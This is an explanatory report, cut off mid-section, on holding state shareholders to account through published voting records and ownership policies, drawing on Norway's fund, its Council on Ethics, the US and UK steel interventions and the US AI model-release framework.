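# Published voting records and ownership policies as a way to hold state investors to account

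## Why can a state shareholder be harder to hold to account than a regulator?

A state investor is a government body that holds shares in companies, such as a sovereign wealth fund (a pool of public savings that a state invests), a public pension fund, a ministry or an agency. Like any other owner, it can press a company to change its conduct, and governments do this for public ends such as keeping a steelworks open or cutting emissions. A government usually has to follow a published procedure when it pursues these ends through a regulator, but often has no such procedure to follow when it acts as an owner.

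The remedies governments and investors have tried mostly involve publishing information. A voting record lists how an investor voted on each proposal at each shareholder meeting. An ownership policy explains why a state owns shares, what it expects of companies and how it will use its rights. Some funds publish their reasons for an exclusion, a decision that bars the fund from holding a company's securities. Many countries also have a stewardship code, a set of national principles on how investors should monitor companies, engage with them, vote at their meetings and report on this work. The best-known example is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which publishes every vote it casts.

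### What a shareholder can do

An ordinary share usually carries a vote. At the annual meeting, shareholders elect directors and vote on shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that an investor, rather than management, puts on the agenda. In many countries they also vote on executives' pay. Many shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board may lawfully ignore one even if a majority supports it.

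A large shareholder can ask for a seat on the board. The seat brings access to confidential papers, but a director generally owes a duty to the company and not to whoever nominated them, which limits how far a government can instruct a director it nominated. A shareholder can also negotiate consent rights, which require the company to get its agreement before taking certain named steps. A golden share is a single special share, usually held by a government, that carries such rights. Shareholders can also try to change what a company does through private dialogue, known as engagement, or they can sell their shares or let it be known that they might.

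Most of a state shareholder's influence leaves little trace. Companies commonly report vote totals but not how each shareholder voted. The state can also engage with companies through letters and meetings that neither side has to disclose. A consent right can influence a company without being used, because a company that expects a veto will drop the plan first.

### Small stakes, control and special deals

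How much of this matters depends on what the state holds. A fund like Norway's owns small stakes in thousands of companies. It seldom decides a vote alone, and its influence comes from voting alongside other investors, talking to management and selling shares. A citizen who wants to check on such a fund has thousands of meetings to review, and hardly any single vote is big enough for a parliament to notice.

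State control is easier to see when the government is the sole owner of a single company, as the British government became when it nationalized British Steel in July 2026 (ABC News, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*, 2026). A sole owner can appoint the board and can hardly disown the results, so everyone knows which minister to ask. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given decision came from the minister or from the managers.

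The contract determines the state's power under a negotiated minority stake or a golden share, so the size of the holding is a poor guide to it. In 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. It agreed, however, to vote as management directs, with minor exceptions (Tierney, 2025, *Intel and the New State Capitalism*). By contrast, its golden share in U.S. Steel, a condition for approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel, gives the president a veto over closing or idling plants. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company would also need the president's approval to reduce or delay $14 billion of planned investment, a higher figure than the companies themselves had just disclosed (Fortune, 2025). Such arrangements look hard to follow from outside, because no general rule sets out what the state's share allows and the parties choose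 how much of the contract to explain.

### One decision, taken both ways

A regulator in a democracy normally acts under a statute that sets out what it may decide and for what purpose. Before it makes a major rule it publishes a draft and takes comments. It gives reasons for its decision, and a company that objects can go to a tribunal or a court, which can strike the decision down. Company law asks for none of this from a shareholder. A vote counts whether or not the holder consulted anybody or had a good reason. (Shareholders still have to obey securities law and their own contracts, of course.)

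Two governments showed the difference in 2025, when each stepped in to keep a steelworks running against the owner's plans.

In early September, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works in Illinois but keep paying the roughly 800 people who worked there. Lutnick then told the company that the president would use the golden share. On Friday, September 19, the company reversed course and said it had "found a solution", which it did not describe. The Wall Street Journal first reported the intervention that day, and the White House confirmed it the following Monday, according to AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025). U.S. Steel declined to discuss its conversations with the administration.

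There may not even have been a formal decision. Fortune (2025) wrote that the president had used his power to halt the shutdown, while the White House spoke only of "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". If a threat is enough, the government doesn't have to issue an order that anyone could read or appeal. In AP's account, neither side explained why this plant had to keep running, who would pay for it, or what would happen when its protection under the agreement runs out in 2027.

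The British government had acted as a regulator in April 2025, before it owned British Steel. Under the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, a minister may issue a notice to a steel company if it appears to the minister that specified assets have fallen out of use or are at risk of doing so, and the minister considers their continued use to be in the public interest. The minister can then give the company written directions, but only to secure the continued and safe use of those assets. A company that disobeys without reasonable excuse commits an offence, and its responsible officers face up to two years in prison. The minister can also take control of the assets or ask the High Court for an injunction. Either House of Parliament can annul the rules on compensation.

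Hansard's *British Steel* (2025) records that the government also promised to update Parliament every four weeks for as long as the special measures lasted. It was still doing so the following February, though the promise had changed to "every four sitting weeks". UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026), a written statement from that month, covers the state of the blast furnaces and the money spent.

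The British bill became law on April 12, 2025, the day the government introduced it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*. The Act contains no duty to consult, to publish a direction or to give reasons for one, and the regular updates depend on a ministerial promise that is not in its text. The comparison with the American golden share is also imperfect, because a minister with emergency powers is not an independent regulator and the golden share itself came out of a national security review. Even so, Parliament voted on the British power and limited its purpose, and a court could test any direction against that purpose. U.S. Steel could perhaps have sued over the meaning of its agreement, but a supplier or taxpayer who disliked the Granite City decision had no obvious way to challenge it. The speed of the British law also weakens a common defence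 of the shareholder's freedom, that public procedure is too slow for emergencies.

### Regulation can be opaque too

Regulators do not necessarily explain themselves any more than owners do. The American system for reviewing AI models before release is a good test of this, because there the government oversees AI developers and does not act as their shareholder.

A presidential order of June 2026 provided for a "voluntary framework". Developers of the most capable models would give the government access to them for 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order cites no statute, and argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory licensing scheme on that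 basis. A voluntary framework needs neither a new law nor ordinary rulemaking. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration completed the framework around the start of August and did not plan to publish it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It went to court on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) put the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, with no outside oversight. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses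 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of October 30, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. One was the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 were emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government relied on national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality, and the privilege that covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

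Critics with different politics object to the framework. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute complains that no other branch or body has a way to question the White House's decisions on frontier models, and wants Congress to write a statute.

A legal mandate does not guarantee that a government will give reasons, least of all where it can invoke security. The voluntary framework arguably avoids the duties of regulation because it is not really regulation, but export controls rest on statute. In June, the Commerce Department used them to require a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic said that the letter imposing this requirement "did not provide specific details of its national security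 concern", as War on the Rocks reported.

The contrast between regulator and shareholder still holds, but less strongly. A regulator must explain itself unless an exemption applies. In the AI dispute, the administration had to name its exemptions record by record, and a judge can reject them. A shareholder has no such duty by default, so it can stay silent without claiming an exemption. Information law does cover a government department in either role, and someone could ask the Commerce Department for its papers on Granite City. But that law does not cover the company's own files, and the exemption for commercial confidentiality, one of several in the AI dispute, would apply to much of what an owner learns from a company.

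### What counts as accountability

Regulators can be secretive and owners can choose to be open, so whether a decision maker is a regulator or an owner is a poor guide to how accountable it is. A definition of accountability that fits both is more useful. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Five questions follow from this definition, and the steel and AI cases already provide some answers.

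- Who explains? Somebody must feel obliged to, even if the obligation is informal. The White House statement on Granite City looks more like an announcement that it was free to make or not.
- To whom? Bovens requires a specific forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The British Steel updates went to Parliament.
- Who may question? The forum must be able to challenge both the information and the conduct. Protect Democracy can contest the withholding of documents in court, but that gives it no way to contest the choice of trusted partners.
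- Who judges? The forum may approve, criticise or condemn. It need not be the actor's boss, and a court usually isn't.
- What follows? A fine, a resignation, a veto or a ruined reputation would all count. The judging body need not impose the consequence itself: auditors expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Some scholars think an actor is accountable if it reports, justifies and debates its conduct. Bovens thinks it must also face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information. A published voting record is a difficult case for him. A bad vote carries no formal penalty, but he counts bad publicity as a consequence, so the record's value for accountability depends largely on whether anyone reads it and can put pressure on the investor over it.

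Transparency means that information is available. Bovens treats it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to examine what an institution publishes.

Legitimacy is a separate concept, with two senses that are easily confused. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to decide, which people argue about by appealing to law, democratic mandate and fair procedure. In the empirical sense, it is legitimate if the public accepts it, or its decision, as rightful, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. The workers at Granite City may have welcomed the president's intervention regardless of its procedure, and a fund can cast a properly authorised vote that most citizens resent. Publishing reasons might therefore make a decision more legitimate in only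 one of the two senses.

### The question about AI

A government that owns part of an AI developer, or holds a golden share in one, could try to influence the company's safety by voting for a safety proposal, blocking the release of a model, pressing the board in private or selling its shares. Each of these would be an ownership-based AI safety decision, and the Granite City case suggests that a government could make one without telling anyone why. Could published votes, ownership policies and reasoned decisions like those Norway developed for ordinary companies give such decisions public legitimacy, and in which of the two senses? The question is harder for AI than for steel because the reasons for a safety decision may include the facts about a model that a government or company most wants to keep secret.

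## What does Norway's fund publish about its votes, and what effect does it have?

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, runs the fund. The fund was worth 22.7 trillion kroner at the end of June 2026, with 72 percent of that in shares, according to NBIM's *The investments*. In 2025 it held shares in 7,201 companies. NBIM usually publishes its votes before these companies' meetings.

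### From guideline to published vote

When it votes, NBIM starts from a public document, its *Global voting guidelines*. By default, it supports the board, because shareholders choose the directors and entrust them with running the company. Some of the exceptions in the guidelines are numerical. In developed markets, for example, NBIM won't vote for a director who sits on more than five boards. Others need judgement, such as the rule against re-electing directors after "material failures" in overseeing climate risks. NBIM will support shareholder proposals that ask for reasonable disclosure about a material sustainability risk, but not proposals that dictate strategy. The guidelines are not binding. NBIM promises consistency only in the sense that it can explain each vote by its principles, which may lead to different votes in different years.

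NBIM votes on 100,000 proposals a year, too many to study by hand, so it uses a voting platform run by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser, which sells investors advice on how to vote. ISS has built NBIM's guidelines into the platform, so the platform can cast votes on standard items without anyone at NBIM reviewing them. Staff step in for unusual proposals, many shareholder proposals and the largest holdings. *Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026) used NBIM's internal records for 2019 to 2022 and found that, for the most common types of management proposal, between 66 and 90 percent of votes went through automatically. Staff reviewed 93 percent of the shareholder proposals on human rights and social issues. An NBIM spokeswoman said in *NBIM prepares to up voting transparency* (2021) that five people worked on voting, with support from portfolio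 managers.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) publishes its voting instructions on its website five days before a shareholder meeting "where practicable". If it is voting against the board's recommendation, it adds an explanation, called a vote rationale. NBIM warns in a disclaimer that it may change its mind, and says the disclosure "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders".

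The number of votes NBIM casts may also differ a good deal from its published holding, according to the disclaimer. One reason is that NBIM lends shares to other investors and cannot vote them while they are on loan. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that it has no policy of always recalling them before a meeting. Based on the fund's balance sheet, about 8 percent of its shares by value were on loan at the end of June 2026. The meeting pages show which way NBIM voted but not how many shares it voted.

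### How the record grew

NBIM began reporting its individual votes annually in 2008. In 2013 it started publishing them the day after each meeting, and its online archive starts from that year.

In August 2014 the fund told the Financial Times that from the following year it would announce its votes at "selected companies" before their meetings, and that it hoped eventually to do so for all companies. Big European investors rarely did this. Some American public pension funds did, but usually too late to affect the debate, according to the newspaper's report, which Dawn (2014) reprinted. Yngve Slyngstad, then the fund's chief executive, confirmed the plan in a speech covered by Board Agenda (2015). He presented it alongside closer contact with boards and more say in who sits on them, so NBIM was thinking about its influence on companies as well as openness from the start.

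NBIM has published explanations for its votes only since April 1, 2020. Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief corporate governance officer, told Reuters that companies and the public needed to understand why the fund sometimes opposed a board. That December, NBIM's new chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, announced that it would publish all its votes five days ahead and said this would make it the world's leading fund in this respect, Board Agenda reported. The policy began in 2021.

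In 2020, the last year before the change, NBIM voted on 121,619 resolutions at 11,871 meetings. NBIM's *Long-term value* reports votes on 108,325 resolutions at 10,873 meetings in 2025, the latest full year. NBIM sided with the board on 94 percent of those resolutions and did not on about 6,500. In the first half of 2026, it voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 meetings.

These percentages understate NBIM's willingness to oppose boards, because most proposals are routine. CIO's *NBIM Touts Governance, Activism Track Record in 2024* reports that NBIM agreed with the board on 95 percent of resolutions that year, but on every item at only about 71 percent of meetings, so it disagreed at least once at more than a quarter of them.

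### One page, line by line

BP's annual meeting on April 23, 2026, had 24 resolutions on its agenda. NBIM's page for the meeting is a table that lists each resolution's short title, the board's recommendation and NBIM's vote.

The first three rows cover the accounts and executive pay. The next ten cover directors, starting with Albert Manifold, who was the chair, though the table lists him like any other director. The rows after that cover the auditors, political donations, and the usual permissions to issue shares, buy them back and call meetings at short notice. NBIM agreed with the board in every row. It voted for all of these items, for row 22, "Adopt New Articles of Association", and for row 23, "Approve Revocation of Resolution 25 (2015) and Resolution 22 (2019)". It voted against row 24, "Approve Shareholder Requisitioned Resolution".

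Readers have to look elsewhere to learn what these votes were about, and a citizen who knew nothing else about BP would probably take this for a dull meeting. The resolutions in row 23 were commitments to climate reporting that BP wanted to drop, arguing that newer standardized reporting had replaced them. The new articles would have let BP hold its annual meetings entirely online. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a climate group, and several pension funds filed the shareholder resolution. They wanted BP to explain how its spending plans, including those for oil and gas, served shareholders.

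NBIM posted its votes on Saturday, April 18, and Reuters followed with a story that The Manila Times ran as *Norway's sovereign wealth fund supports BP chair's election* (2026). Brynn O'Brien of ACCR called NBIM's position "out of step" with other long-term investors. Glass Lewis, the other big proxy adviser, and a forum of British local authority pension funds had recommended voting against Manifold. NBIM owned 2.98 percent of BP at the end of 2025, making it one of the largest shareholders.

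The table below shows NBIM's votes on the contested items alongside the official count in BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026). The new articles and the revocation each needed 75 percent to pass, as ACCR pointed out after the meeting.

| Resolution | NBIM's vote | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect Albert Manifold, the chair | For | 81.77% | Passed |
| New articles, allowing online-only meetings | For | 47.12% | Failed |
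| Drop the 2015 and 2019 climate reporting resolutions | For | 47.47% | Failed |
| ACCR's resolution on spending plans | Against | 25.85% | Failed |

NBIM's vote decided none of these, but on two of them more than half the votes went against the board, which NBIM supported. NBIM's page doesn't include its reasons for either vote, or for supporting the chair, because NBIM only commits to explaining its votes when it opposes a board. This seems the wrong way round for a meeting like BP's, where NBIM's support needed explaining because Glass Lewis and several pension funds opposed the board.

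Manifest's *BP’s AGM votes* points out, for example, that BP had bundled several constitutional changes into the resolution on its new articles, so shareholders could not accept some and reject others. NBIM's own guidelines rule out supporting a bundled resolution unless everything in it is acceptable. Presumably NBIM found all of BP's changes acceptable, but it didn't say so. Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, also announced its BP vote early. It said it opposed Manifold because the board wanted open-ended freedom to hold online-only meetings and had kept a resolution by another climate group, Follow This, off the agenda.

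A month later, BP's board removed Manifold over what it called governance and conduct concerns, CBS News' *Oil giant BP ousts recently appointed chair over governance concerns* reported. He said BP had fired him without warning or explanation and that he would contest its account, according to Bloomberg's *BP’s Ousted Chair Says He Was Fired Without Explanation* (2026). This doesn't prove that NBIM voted badly, since the board itself said it was surprised. But the fund had published only the word "For", with no explanation of why it supported him.

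### Reasons by the paragraph

On the BP page, NBIM explains only its vote against ACCR's resolution. It was agreeing with the board and could have given no explanation, as when it opposed a climate resolution three years earlier (NBIM's *BP Plc* (2023) contains no explanations). In 2026 it wrote that it would not support a proposal that "appears to be overly prescriptive" about strategy, "or that sets unrealistic timeframes, targets or methods".

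This sentence comes almost word for word from the guidelines. It covers several possible objections, so a reader can't tell which applied. NBIM used the same sentence about a proposal asking another company to report on how it would create value if demand for oil and gas fell. Both proposals asked for information, which the guidelines generally favour when the request is reasonable and the risk is material. There may well have been a good argument that these two went too far, but NBIM would have had to discuss the specific proposals to make it.

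Other pages have the same problem, and some are harder to follow. NBIM opposed one company's plan to issue up to 10 percent more shares without offering them to existing shareholders first, although its guidelines allow up to 20 percent in developed markets. The published reason was a paragraph about shares with unequal voting rights, so the company probably had two classes of share, but readers have to work that out. At another company, NBIM voted against the auditor and published a paragraph that mentions independence, doubts about the accounts and excessive fees, but it did not specify which applied.

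NBIM sometimes gives specific reasons for its votes. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on a share award worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, its chief executive. NBIM wrote that it appreciated the value created under Musk but was concerned about the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. On the same page, it explained its votes against two directors, Ira Ehrenpreis and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, with the same long paragraph, which covers a wide range of possible board failings, from ignoring shareholders to harming the environment. NBIM gave no reason for voting against letting Tesla invest in xAI, Musk's AI company. Its rule on explanations did not apply because Tesla's board had made no recommendation on that proposal.

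Standard text is understandable given how many votes the fund casts and how few staff it has, and it at least lets a company see which rule it broke. It works best when the rule is a number anyone can check, but badly for contested decisions, which the public is most likely to ask about.

The voting pages also leave out NBIM's private discussions with companies. NBIM held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025, and discussed governance or sustainability at 1,498 of those meetings. It publishes these totals, but a voting page doesn't show whether NBIM had met the company, what it asked for or whether the company gave it something in return. NBIM might have voted for the board because it was satisfied all along, or because it had won a concession shortly before the vote.

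### What early publication does to other votes

It is hard to measure whether NBIM changes how other investors vote. A proposal bad enough for NBIM to oppose will usually put off other investors too, so high opposition might have nothing to do with NBIM.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues got around this by using a quirk of the voting system. Large investors vote through online platforms, which stop accepting votes some days before the meeting. The deadline differs between companies for dull administrative reasons, such as how long the company's registrar takes to process votes. NBIM always publishes five days ahead. At some companies, then, other investors could still change their votes after seeing NBIM's, and at others they were too late. The researchers compared how opposition changed in the two groups once NBIM started publishing early in 2021:

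effect = (change in opposition where others could still react) − (change in opposition where they could not)

The study subtracted NBIM's own votes and accounted for the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis. The final sample had 7,139 management proposals that NBIM opposed and 2,438 shareholder proposals, from 1,780 companies in 49 countries between 2019 and October 2022.

When NBIM announced that it would oppose management, other shareholders' votes against the proposal rose by 2.8 percentage points on average. Opposition was about 12 points higher when ISS recommended voting against and 6.5 points higher when Glass Lewis did, though these two figures are correlations and probably overstate the advisers' influence. NBIM therefore has perhaps a quarter of the apparent influence of ISS, which sells voting advice. That seems like a lot for a fund that publishes its voting intentions for free.

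The effect was 3.2 points when NBIM's explanation involved judgement, and too small to distinguish from zero when NBIM was applying a numerical threshold. Votes that staff had reviewed by hand also seemed to influence other investors considerably more than automatic ones, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers treat these comparisons as descriptive because NBIM doesn't choose at random which votes to review. The results are consistent with the idea that other investors react when they learn something they couldn't have worked out from the guidelines.

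A shift of 2.8 points rarely changes the result, because most proposals pass easily. It can matter for a director's career, though. Each extra percentage point of opposition that came about in this way raised the chance that the director would leave within two years by 2.1 percentage points. Only about 2.1 percent of directors left within two years in the first place, so this would double the rate. I would be inclined to

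 treat the doubling with caution, because the estimate covers only directors whose votes NBIM's announcement actually shifted, and the statistical test for the strength of the method only just clears the usual bar.

One of the three researchers, Alexis Wegerich, works at NBIM, and outsiders can't fully repeat the analysis because some of the data are confidential. Nearly all American companies have late deadlines, so there are almost no others in the United States to compare them with. Without American companies, the main estimate falls slightly, to between 2.3 and 2.6 points, and becomes less precise. The estimated effect is larger, at 4.9 points, for shareholder proposals that NBIM supported, but this rests mostly on comparing the United States and Japan with Italy and Poland, and the researchers advise caution.

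In a second study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement* (2026), Mary Ellen Carter and three colleagues analyzed over 174,000 proposals at more than 2,200 US companies from 2013 to 2024. Support for proposals that NBIM opposed fell significantly further once the fund announced its votes in advance. The effect was strongest in director elections, and it was larger when ISS and Glass Lewis disagreed. The study mainly compares the years before and after 2021, so other changes over the period could more easily account for its results than for those of the deadline study. But the two studies found effects in the same direction using different methods.

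Carter and her colleagues also found that NBIM's position had more influence when it had met the company before the vote. They suggest that other investors take a "no" after a meeting as a sign that NBIM learned something there. If so, part of the published vote's influence comes from conversations that the public cannot see.

In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand also began publishing its votes five days before shareholder meetings. Olsen (2024), in *Update to voting procedures*, cited an earlier version of the deadline study and said one reason for the change was to increase Storebrand's influence on other shareholders. In its disclaimer, NBIM denies that it publishes early for this purpose, perhaps because American rules impose extra duties on investors who act as a group. Whatever NBIM intends, early publication gives a state fund more power over companies, so citizens have more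 reason to want an account of how the fund uses that power.

### The American record: Form N-PX

The United States has longer experience with compulsory disclosure. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule that makes mutual funds publish their votes every year on Form N-PX. Funds file it by the end of August for the twelve months to the end of June, so a vote can be more than a year old when it becomes public. Funds don't have to explain their votes. The form now goes further than NBIM's pages in one respect, because amendments that took effect in 2024 require funds to report how many shares they voted and how many they had lent out and not recalled.

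Supporters of the rule hoped it would discourage conflicts of interest. Many fund managers also run pension plans for the companies whose shares they hold, and may not want to upset a client. Gerald Davis and E. Han Kim tested this in *Business Ties and Proxy Voting by Mutual Funds* (2007), using the first filings under the rule, which gave people outside the industry their first chance to test it properly. Fund families with more of this business voted with management more often overall, but they were no more likely to do so at client companies than at others.

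It is less clear that the disclosure rule changed how funds voted. Martijn Cremers and Roberta Romano (2011) studied votes on share-based pay plans for executives before and after the rule. They found no drop in mutual funds' support for management, and some signs of an increase. The finding is not conclusive, because individual votes were secret in the earlier years and they had to infer them from ownership data and vote totals. But it gives little support to the idea that publication alone makes an investor tougher on boards.

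The American and Norwegian results are compatible. When an investor announces its vote early, other shareholders can act on that information. A filing in August comes too late for that, but it works well for checking how a fund voted.

### Who checks the fund

Norway's parliament, the Storting, sets the legal framework for the fund. The Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for it, and the central bank's executive board delegates daily management to NBIM. Each of these bodies can demand explanations from those below it, but they can hardly follow 108,000 votes, so journalists and campaigners do much of the close reading.

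Framtiden i våre hender (Future in Our Hands), a Norwegian environmental group, may be the most persistent reader of the fund's voting records. It first reviewed NBIM's votes at 19 important company meetings in 2023. It concluded that the fund had fallen short of its own climate plan, while several Danish, Dutch and Norwegian investors had consistently backed climate resolutions. In its report on 2025, the group examined 23 votes at 12 oil and gas producers and found that NBIM had used director elections to show disapproval only three times, at Petrobras, ExxonMobil and Chevron, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*.

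The group chose the meetings and has a clear view of how the fund should vote, so its verdict is not neutral. NBIM could reply that its job is to make money and that it does much of its climate work in private meetings. But because the votes are published, the two sides can argue about particular votes, and a third party can check who is right. Outsiders have a much harder time assessing claims about what happened in a private meeting.

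NBIM supported 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability in 2025, down from 160 the year before, IPE reported. A reader can't tell from those two numbers whether the fund had become less willing to support them or the proposals had become fewer or worse.

By Bovens's definition, this is a fairly weak form of accountability. Campaigners can judge a vote and embarrass NBIM over it, but they can't make it answer, and it has usually voted by the time they finish their report. The five days' notice lets them object beforehand, as ACCR did over BP, but leaves little time to persuade the central bank to change its vote.

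### Musk and the cost of open dissent

NBIM's openness can also annoy the companies it invests in. In 2018 it opposed a share award for Musk, which Tesla asked shareholders to ratify again in June 2024, when it was worth $56 billion. Five days before the meeting, NBIM announced that it would vote against, citing the award's size and structure, dilution and Tesla's reliance on Musk (Fortune, 2024). Most shareholders voted in favour.

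That October, Tangen invited Musk to dinner at his home in Oslo with several other chief executives. Musk declined by text message, complaining that Tangen had turned down a rare request for a favour and should not ask for one himself until he had made amends. He added, "Friends are as friends do." Tangen replied that he understood, and that as a large shareholder "we cheer for you". *Elon Musk gave the cold shoulder to Norway’s $1.4 trillion sovereign wealth* (Confino, 2025) describes the exchange in detail.

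Tangen later said he assumed the favour was the pay vote, though he and Musk had never discussed it. He also said that a separate department handled such votes. If his assumption was right, Musk thought a state fund's chief executive could give its vote to a friend. Published guidelines help a fund resist that kind of pressure. NBIM could point to a rule it applied to everyone, and anyone who looked would have seen a sudden exception for Tesla.

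The public learned of the messages through Norway's freedom of information law. NBIM first released only part of the exchange. It had decided that the messages were not public documents, and its head of communications also mentioned the importance of the fund's relationship with Tesla, according to European Pensions' *NBIM reveals messages between Nicolai Tangen and Elon Musk*. NBIM released the rest after the news website E24 complained to the civil ombudsman, IPE reported. When Musk asked whether Tangen had sent his texts to the press, Tangen replied that they were automatically public, which left out NBIM's initial decision to withhold some of them.

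Tangen called the information law "a cornerstone of Norwegian democracy" at a press conference in January 2025. But he said it was sometimes hard to explain to foreigners, and that too little privacy could damage the fund's dialogue with companies. He also promised to be more formal in his text messages. This loss of privacy does real harm if executives become less willing to talk, although a more guarded chief executive may simply leave less for journalists to find.

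The known damage from the Tesla vote was a missed dinner and conference and some bad feeling. NBIM still announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Musk's next pay award, worth up to $1 trillion, as Semafor's *Norway investment giant opposes Musk’s $1T Tesla pay* (2025) reported two days before the shareholder meeting.

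## How did Norway's Council on Ethics explain its exclusion decisions?

When Norway's fund excluded a company because of its conduct, the public could usually read the Council on Ethics' recommendation, which set out evidence and argument over several pages, with footnotes. By contrast, NBIM seldom gives more than a paragraph of reasons for a vote. The Council, an independent body of five members, assessed companies in the fund against ethical criteria. It wrote these recommendations for about 21 years, until the government suspended the system in November 2025.

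### Why Norway set up a council

The fund began buying shares in 1998, which made the Norwegian state part-owner of some companies that Norwegians objected to. In a 2001 debate, members of parliament singled out Singapore Technologies Engineering, a maker of anti-personnel mines, and Norway excluded it the next year (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025, *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*). The government then appointed a committee to propose general rules. The committee argued that owning shares in a company can amount to complicity if the owner can expect the company to commit gross unethical acts. The government adopted ethical guidelines on this basis in 2004, and a royal decree of November 19 that year created the Council (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Council on Ethics*).

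The Ministry of Finance appointed the council's members for four-year terms and, under the later rules, chose them from candidates that Norges Bank proposed. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* lists as members a former chief executive of the industrial company Norsk Hydro, a lawyer at the oil company Equinor, a plant ecologist, a former deputy governor of Norges Bank and a specialist in the law of war. The council had nine staff and a budget of 20.3 million kroner to monitor the fund's whole portfolio.

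### Products and conduct

A company could breach the guidelines through its products or its conduct. Altiorem's *Guidelines for observation and exclusion of companies* summarizes the product criteria, which barred the fund from owning makers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, tobacco, and recreational cannabis. Mining companies and power producers could also be excluded if they got 30 percent or more of their income from thermal coal, or exceeded certain absolute limits.

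Most exclusions based on a company's products needed little argument. In the Los Angeles Times' *Norway puts its money where its ethics are*, a finance ministry official called selling shares in cluster bomb makers "a fairly binary decision". Nuclear weapons were harder because they have hundreds of specially made parts, and in 2017 the Council hired an expert to advise on which ones should count. The Council had not considered making a submarine able to carry nuclear missiles enough for exclusion, but a 2021 revision of the guidelines made it grounds for exclusion.

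The conduct criteria covered serious or systematic human rights violations, abuses in war, arms sales to certain states, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, and gross corruption or other serious financial crime. A final criterion covered other particularly serious breaches of ethical norms. The wording was that the fund "may" exclude a company, which left much more to judgement. One reason was that nobody could investigate every company that might qualify.

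Coal exclusions were an exception to the practice of publishing a Council recommendation. From 2016 Norges Bank could exclude coal companies without one, and by the end of 2025 it had excluded 65 with no involvement from the Council, more than under any other criterion.

### The test of unacceptable risk

In conduct cases, the Council asked whether there was an "unacceptable risk" that a company was contributing to serious violations or would do so in future. *Recommendation of 15 November 2005* (2005), which concerned Walmart, explains how the Council interpreted this phrase. The Council did not have to prove that violations would happen. How much risk was acceptable depended on how serious the violations were. Past misconduct was not a ground for exclusion in itself, but it could indicate what the company would do next.

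The Council looked for four things:

- a link between the company's operations and the violations, which the fund could see;
- violations that served the company's interests or made business easier for it;
- active involvement by the company, or knowledge of the violations without an attempt to prevent them;
- violations that were still going on, or an unacceptable risk of new ones.

A company with a terrible record could stay in the fund if it had convincingly changed, so many cases were mainly about prevention. The Council had learned that companies did not always follow their own written policies, so it asked for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and evidence that managers had carried out their plans.

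A later expert committee, which reported in 2020, clarified that "contribute" had its ordinary meaning and did not require complicity in the legal sense. It also said that the link between company and violation could be looser if the violation was particularly serious and easy to foresee. This mattered most for companies that sell to governments that then commit the abuses themselves.

### From allegation to decision

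The Council found cases through two news-monitoring services, its own database searches, tips from outside groups, and surveys of industries where it expected problems. In 2025 it worked on 395 cases involving 363 companies. It closed 174 of that year's 261 new cases without making a recommendation or passing information to Norges Bank.

If a case looked serious, staff gathered documents and talked to experts. For factories and plantations they often hired consultants, who usually examined several companies in the same country or industry so that the Council could compare them. The company could give its side early on. If the Council was leaning towards recommending exclusion or observation over the company's conduct, the company could also comment on the draft recommendation.

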